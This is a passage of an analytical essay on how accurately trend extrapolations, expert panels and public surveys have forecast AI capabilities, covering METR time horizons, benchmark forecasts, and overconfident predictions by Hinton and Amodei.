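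In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double its estimate for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released the two models only two and a half months apart. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate had a very wide confidence interval, so it was weak evidence for such a large revision. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes just over three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The same growth from 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, gives only 44 hours.

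But given other evidence, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of fast progress. METR's set contained 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), projects that would take a person weeks or months.

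In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The January forecast and the March revision were about different quantities, although at face value the January forecast was nearly right and the revision made it much worse.

In January, Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would report. Cotra started from the task set then in use and expected METR to need new tasks, but deliberately did not adjust the forecast for them. The 27-hour horizon can therefore count as the outcome, unless METR reports a longer one before the end of December.

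The March guess was about what METR would find if it could measure the strongest systems on software tasks like those in its existing set. METR can't do that because the existing set is unreliable above 16 hours. The November figure comes from new, harder tasks, and an AI that manages 27 hours on those might manage more on the older kind, so we can't be sure whether the guess was right. It was probably too high. For it to be right, the AI's horizon would have to be almost four times as long on the older kind of task, and the previous change of tasks raised the horizons of recent models by between 7% and 55%.

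The staff poll also looks good so far. If 27 hours is still the longest horizon at the end of the year, the answers will be "yes" for 16 hours and "no" for 32. The average forecasts would then get Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.08, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25 on each question. These scores would be only modest evidence of skill, because one measurement settles both questions.

### Ten predictions about particular tasks

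In January, Cotra also forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, choosing one easier and one harder task in each of five fields. Cotra gave each easier task about an 80% chance and each harder one about a 20% chance, then scored all ten forecasts in August with the help of two AI models.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
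| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a complex card game | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not reached |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not reached |
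| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game from one paragraph | Probably reached | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired classic | Not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Arguable |

Cotra judged mathematics to be well ahead of the forecast, the two game fields a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

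The evidence for that overall figure is thin, because it depends on how one task is judged. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would be able to do about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of the year. On 13 August about 60% of the forecast period had passed, so at a steady pace AI would have been able to do three of the ten tasks. It could do three, or four if the mathematics paper counts. That task is borderline because AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. If the task counts, progress was a third faster than forecast; otherwise it was exactly as forecast.

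Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, so that result was clear, but scoring the birthday party took judgement. The two AI models helping Cotra gave different answers. One was that an AI had probably organised a party without anyone publishing it, and the other was that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second. Cotra also points out that the tasks were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

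### Statistical forecasts of benchmark scores

Cotra adjusted a trend by judgement. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which statistical procedure works best before using it. They compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. The simplest fits an S-curve to scores plotted against release dates. Another predicts the score from the amount of computation used in training. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve.

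One general measure of a model's capabilities is a single number that summarises its results on many benchmarks. Another is its Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, which is calculated from votes on a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A forecaster can extend a trend in Elo ratings further than a trend in percentages because Elo ratings have no upper limit. But a rating only shows how a model compares with the others on the site, and those change.

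The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and checking its predictions against newer ones. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from release dates, 9.5 points when they used Elo as an intermediate step, and 8.2 points when they used the benchmark summary instead. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results show little about accuracy a year ahead.

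In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" used the Elo method to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, it predicted 54% for models with a simple scaffold (the software around a model) and 87% with the best available one. The gap is so large because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the paper's own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

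Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems mentioned earlier, was much too low. They predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expected AI to reach 1, the expert baseline, around December 2026. According to Cotra, the best systems already scored above 1 by mid-January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because their method left out a recent advance, the training of models to reason at length before answering. Their 95% interval for reaching 1 contained the result, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, and few people could plan around a range of almost eight years. Better scaffolds may also explain part of the miss, since the forecast used RE-Bench data from models that METR had put little effort into setting up.

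The SWE-bench forecast is less informative. According to a comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best score was about 75% by August 2025. That left 12 points to gain in five months, at a level where an S-curve is already flattening. The method also assumed that scores could rise to 100%, which faulty tasks would prevent. OpenAI has since stopped evaluating its models on the benchmark and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities*, cited in *Position* (2026), a paper on coding tests.

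### When a trend breaks

A new training method can change the rate of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis from early 2026, argues that reinforcement learning cut the doubling time from about seven months to about 3.5. AI companies could increase this kind of training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they can't once the share is large. The analysis therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

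METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of that slowdown yet, although a rate fitted over a long period could hide a change in the last few months. Epoch AI found some support for the proposed cause, because progress did not speed up on one test that models take without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

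A trend can break soon after someone extends it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast of how long a task AI can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that it was probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is rough because the model had nearly saturated their tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes they had forecast for 2028.

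AI may also be starting to speed up its own progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a composite index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of the acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence. If AI's help was the cause, the doubling time will get shorter as AI improves, and forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will be too low.

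Other breaks in a trend come from the test, not from AI. Saturation can flatten a trend, and a change of tasks can create a false one. If Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks and a new model has one of 27 hours on different tasks a year later, the horizon seems to have doubled every 4.8 months, whereas METR's estimate is 3.6 months. Figures from different task sets shouldn't go on the same line unless someone has tested at least a few of the same models on both.

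The 50% horizon can also differ greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as it is on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be four times as long. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes, so a mistake rarely ruins the project. An AI that could notice and repair every mistake would have no limit on task length, so at some point each doubling should become easier than the one before. A straight line on a logarithmic plot would then underestimate the horizon.

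For everyday research work, the trend seems to err the other way, by overstating the length of tasks AI can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths derived from the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the derived lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are approximate, because Naam infers the derived lengths from models' scores on Epoch's index. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months of progress at METR's current rate, so applying the trend to the wrong kind of work can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong doubling time for a one-year forecast.

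### Why forecasters extend trends anyway

Although trends can fail in many ways, extending one has often been more accurate than following a persuasive argument for abandoning it. In early 2025 there were good reasons to expect a jump, as companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. Greenblatt thought this might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending the old seven-month doubling from about one hour in March gives about 1.6 hours for August, which is 28% too low. A forecast of eight hours would have been 3.5 times the actual figure.

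Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the calculation doesn't force the horizons to follow a steady trend. When METR compared several curves on models from 2019 to early 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. AI companies changed their training methods several times in those years. Past breakthroughs helped to produce the slope, so a forecaster who adds extra growth for the next one may be counting it twice.

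Trend rules also performed well against human forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and anyone can check the calculation behind them. If two forecasters who use trends disagree about 2027, they can find out whether they chose different starting values, doubling times or tasks. Finding the source of a disagreement is much harder when each forecaster has only an overall impression of where AI is going.

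Forecasters also have to decide how far ahead to extend the line. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated aggressively six months ahead and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It added that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

Over six months, the choice of doubling time matters fairly little. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months give 49 and 86 hours for May 2027, but about 950 and 28,000 hours for November 2029. Those last two figures are roughly five and a half months and fourteen years of one person's full-time work. To check even the lower figure directly, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person several months.

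## What expert panels and survey respondents predicted, and what happened

Another way to forecast AI ability is to ask people. They can consider things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a rumoured model or a new training method, but they also misread questions and start from outdated figures. Three projects have asked enough people precise questions about AI to produce a useful record. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Between the two, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey about what would happen in 2025.

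### Recruitment, wording and pay

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, found that the 421 respondents were mostly junior. About 73% had some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People with these views probably follow AI closely, but they may also be inclined to expect fast progress.

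*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers sought experts whom policymakers would consult. They listed about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and let invitees recommend others. They ended up with 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

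The experts who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Among the panel's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The organisers corrected for this by weighting the responses. If a group was twice as common among respondents as among the people invited, each of its members counted about half as much. The weighting barely changed the main results, but it can only correct for differences the organisers measured.

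Wording also affects the answers. When the panel forecasts a quantity, each member usually gives three numbers. For the best score by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the experts' median answers were 23%, 31% and 41%, meaning a one-in-four chance of a score below 23%, an even chance of one below 31%, and a one-in-four chance of one above 41%. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in schools because so many people misunderstood it. Another question asked what panel members would say in 2030 about the pace of progress. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the organisers misreported the answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress itself.

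Sarma and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Forecasters usually see the current value before they answer, so they may anchor on it. Some surveys of AI researchers ask for dates instead of scores, which take more work to analyse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst must fit a smooth curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

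The panel pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy. The prizes follow scoring rules like the Brier score, so members do best by reporting what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Many earlier surveys of AI researchers paid respondents the same regardless of accuracy, or asked questions too vague to score.

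### Why the median usually beats the individual

Organisers usually combine the answers by taking the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted. On every question, the median is at least as close to the result as half of the forecasters' answers. If the result is above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further away, and the reverse is true if the result is below it. An individual can easily beat the median on one question, but to beat it over many questions they have to keep choosing the correct side of it, and few will manage that if people's errors are unrelated.

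For probabilities, there is a similar result about the mean. If pᵢ is each person's forecast, p̄ is the mean forecast and o is the outcome, then

mean of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the average of the individual Brier scores. The first term on the right is the Brier score of the mean forecast, and the second measures how much people disagree. Since the second term can't be negative, the mean forecast never scores worse than the average individual. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average about 0.45. Their mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.36.

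The median has no such guarantee for its Brier score, but careless answers affect it less than they affect the mean. If five people forecast benchmark scores of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 100%, the mean is 50% and the median is 40%. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have developed cleverer ways of combining forecasts, but the simple median does well in many settings.

Combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. If nearly everybody expects AI to improve too slowly, the median will be too low, and the same few optimists will repeatedly beat it. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help either. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, whereas a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

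### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants earned rewards for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

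| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave higher probabilities to all four outcomes, and the product of their probabilities is about 65 times the product of those in the other column. The outcomes aren't independent, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than a factor of 65.

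The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may have come closer on AI simply because they expected more change in every field and AI was where it happened. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

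Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat the trend rule. At least on these questions, spending a few minutes extending past trends would therefore have worked about as well as four months of work by 169 people. The tournament also produced written arguments and forecasts on questions with no past data, which extending a trend can't provide.

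### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest collected forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, nearly all for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions, which came with the best scores at the time and detailed rules for deciding the outcomes. The last column of the table covers the respondents who also gave an 80% range, which is a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

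| Benchmark | Best score shown | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

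The median forecast was much closer to the result than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. It was nearly exact on two, too high on one and too low on two. On average, about 81% of people's ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have, though only 127 to 149 people gave valid ranges for each benchmark.

Some of the results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 comes from a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of its tasks in July.

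The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was less than a point from the result, but that was partly luck. On 20 December, in the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that about a third of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and two-thirds after it.

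### Why the respondents missed Cybench and revenue

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written and suggested two reasons. Some respondents had relied on a general impression that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores that might attract unwelcome attention, but the companies did publish them.

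The survey had also told respondents that the best score was 35%, because Binksmith and colleagues were unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected an increase of 27 points. Adding that to 45% gives 72%, so the outdated score could explain about half of the error.

The same problem affected the revenue forecast. Respondents predicted that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have taken $6.4 billion to about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for perhaps 40% of the error. The rest arose because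 revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating from growth of two or three times a year.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose as described, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, which is no better than answering 50% each time.

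Epoch AI thinks the 30% was low partly because of how respondents read OpenAI's definition. A model qualified as high-risk if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that new threats were unlikely, which was probably right, but they also doubted that models could give beginners much help. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI stopped rating that risk in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question on chemical, biological and nuclear threats too, since OpenAI had changed its definitions, but Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes". When a question depends on a company's own ratings, forecasters have to predict how the company will define and rate risks as well as what its models will be able to do.

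Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted results on the five benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2050.

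AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group, ran the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI adds to what people can do). It closed on 25 January 2026. The questions cover the whole year, so nobody can fully score the forecasts until January 2027.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute intends to question the same people every month for at least three years. If two surveys of different people give different results, it is hard to tell whether opinions changed or the difference comes from who was asked. With a fixed panel, the organisers can see which members change their minds and later check whether they were right to do so.

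In mid-2025, the median expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 31% by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Members of the public predicted 27%, 38% and 50%. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 40%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026, which is above the experts' forecast for 2030. The median expert had given a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 93% by the end of 2030.

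In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts pointed to earlier benchmarks such as MATH, where scores rose from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024. Those with low forecasts argued that the fastest progress was over, or that there was too little good mathematical writing to train on. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

The experts also expected slower progress in research mathematics than occurred. The median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate for solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, which its AI agents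 had found. The panel's forecast was not absurd, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

A programming benchmark gave a similar result within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted a best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader pointed out in a comment that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than a jump from one to five suggests. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out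 of 15.

### The time-horizon forecast of spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panel members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. They knew that the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that the median expert and superforecaster had predicted for the year and slightly more than the public's median forecast.

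The forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is about 1.2 doublings. With a little over eight months left in the year, that meant one doubling every seven months, the old long-run rate. METR had already published a doubling time of 131 days for models from 2023 onwards, which would have given a forecast of about 5.8 hours. (METR's doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon has probably grown at a similar rate.) Todd, a panel member, predicted 6 hours and in October considered that forecast on track.

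Panel members also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The expert median is hard to reconcile with the same group's forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027 if it doubled every seven months. For it to take until 2030, each doubling would have to take roughly two and a half to three years. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many picked a date that felt reasonable without working out the growth rate it implied.

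The panel has also had trouble with outdated starting figures. Its forecasters saw an estimate by economists that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours in the United States. The economists later revised this to a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. Most panel members expected about 4% by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the result was 5.7%. They thought they were predicting that use would double in about a year, but their forecast amounted to no growth from the revised figure.

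The panel's later surveys add little to this record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concerns catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey from June and July 2026, which was mostly about health and economic growth in the decades after 2030. But the spring survey repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. The average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Most members had changed their answers by less than one level after nine months in which AI exceeded several of their forecasts.

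### Why the 2025 survey came closer than the tournament

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast up to 33 months ahead, while AI Digest's respondents forecast about a year ahead. As with trend lines, misjudging the rate of progress causes larger errors in longer forecasts.

Forecasters in 2022 also had less to extrapolate from. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of its experts specialised in risks other than AI. AI Digest's respondents mostly followed AI closely, and the survey gave them recent scores for every benchmark.

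FrontierMath helps separate these explanations, because two groups predicted its best score for the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% with about a year to go. The following summer, with about half a year to go, the panel's experts predicted 31% and were further from the result, so a shorter wait doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The panel had seen a lower starting score, 19%, because Epoch AI's own test of the models gave lower results than OpenAI's. This could explain about half of the difference between the two forecasts. The rest may be because AI Digest's respondents were more inclined to expect fast progress.

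That inclination alone did not produce high forecasts. AI Digest's early respondents came from the same readership as the later ones, but they predicted only about 11%. FrontierMath was about a month old and no model had scored above 2%, so they had no trend to extend. The announcement of a single new score raised the median forecast by about 40 points. The available data seems to have affected forecasts more than the respondents' inclination did, although one benchmark can't establish that.

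Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress in early 2025. First, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, which proved too low when the fast trend continued. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated that at the low end of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points in each later period will soon be far too low.

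### Which questions people ask, and which ones resolve first

These results probably exaggerate how much people underestimate AI. One reason is that some forecasts can be proved too low long before they could be proved too high. When AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026, the forecast of 75% by 2030 was clearly too low. If AI had still been at 45%, nobody could have called the forecast too high until the end of 2030. Anyone who scores a panel's long-term forecasts early will therefore find mostly underestimates.

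A fairer test uses only questions that have reached their deadline. For the panel, these include its end-of-2025 forecasts for FrontierMath and AI use at work. Both were too low by about a quarter to a third of the actual result, a much smaller error than being more than four years late. The FrontierMath result was also just inside the range that the median expert had given.

How accurate forecasters appear also depends on the subject of the questions. About half of AI Digest's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, where companies work hard to raise scores. One of the panel's experts observed that many benchmarks are designed to be just within reach of current AI. Scores on such benchmarks are likely to rise a lot, so forecasters who expect fast progress will look good. The same people might do badly on questions about robots or hospital waiting times. On the tournament's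 climate questions, both groups expected too much. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Several of the panel's misses may also share a cause. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem all involve mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the answers. An expert who underestimated the gains from training on checkable answers would have got all four wrong.

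The panel has also forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2027. That share depends on roads, regulators and the cost of cars as much as on AI. The median expert predicted 7% and the median superforecaster 2%, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024.

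## Forecasts that expected too much too soon

Expert panels and surveys mostly underestimated AI, but several famous forecasts overestimated it. They include Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists, Dario Amodei's forecast about computer code, and parts of the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026.

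Demand for radiologists has risen by 26% in ten years, or about 2.3% a year, as Dans (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton has since admitted that his prediction about jobs was wrong, according to Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*.

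The claim about ability is harder to score, because Hinton didn't say which images or radiologists he meant, or how he would measure "better". An AI could beat most doctors on a fixed set of chest X-rays and still miss rare conditions on other scans. Even an AI that was clearly better at reading images would not necessarily have replaced radiologists, who also discuss findings with other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the report. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) makes the same point about work in general, that AI may take over many tasks without taking over whole jobs.

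Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists required much more certainty than the forecast behind it did. An American doctor who began specialist training in radiology in 2016 finished in about 2021. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees, they would now lack about five years' worth of new radiologists and could not replace them quickly.

Some commentary also cites a shortage of imaging staff, which is weak evidence about Hinton's forecast because technologists take the images and radiologists interpret them. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market its size, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

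### Amodei on code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first forecast was therefore due by September 2025 at the latest, and the second by March 2026.

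Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. In the talk, Amodei gave a confidence level of 70% to 80% for a broader forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, but gave no probability for the forecast about code.

The forecast became stronger as it spread. Fortune (2025) quoted the twelve-month sentence correctly, but its photo caption dropped "may" and "essentially" and said AI would be writing all code by the same time the following year.

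In September 2025, AI was clearly not writing 90% of the world's code. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures from that quarter agree with it. In a survey of 1,129 senior developers, about 48% said AI assisted with 10% to 50% of their code, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

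Amodei replied that Anthropic had reached 90%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in October 2025. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into its main codebase. Some teams had reached 90%, and the company-wide share was closer to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and throw away.

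Later figures also depend on what people counted. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Nolan (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool had not written any code by hand for more than two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports 90% in November.

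| Date | Code counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Merged at Anthropic | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | Merged at Anthropic | About 50% |
| January 2026 | One senior Anthropic engineer's | 100% |
| May 2026 | Merged at Anthropic | More than 80% |
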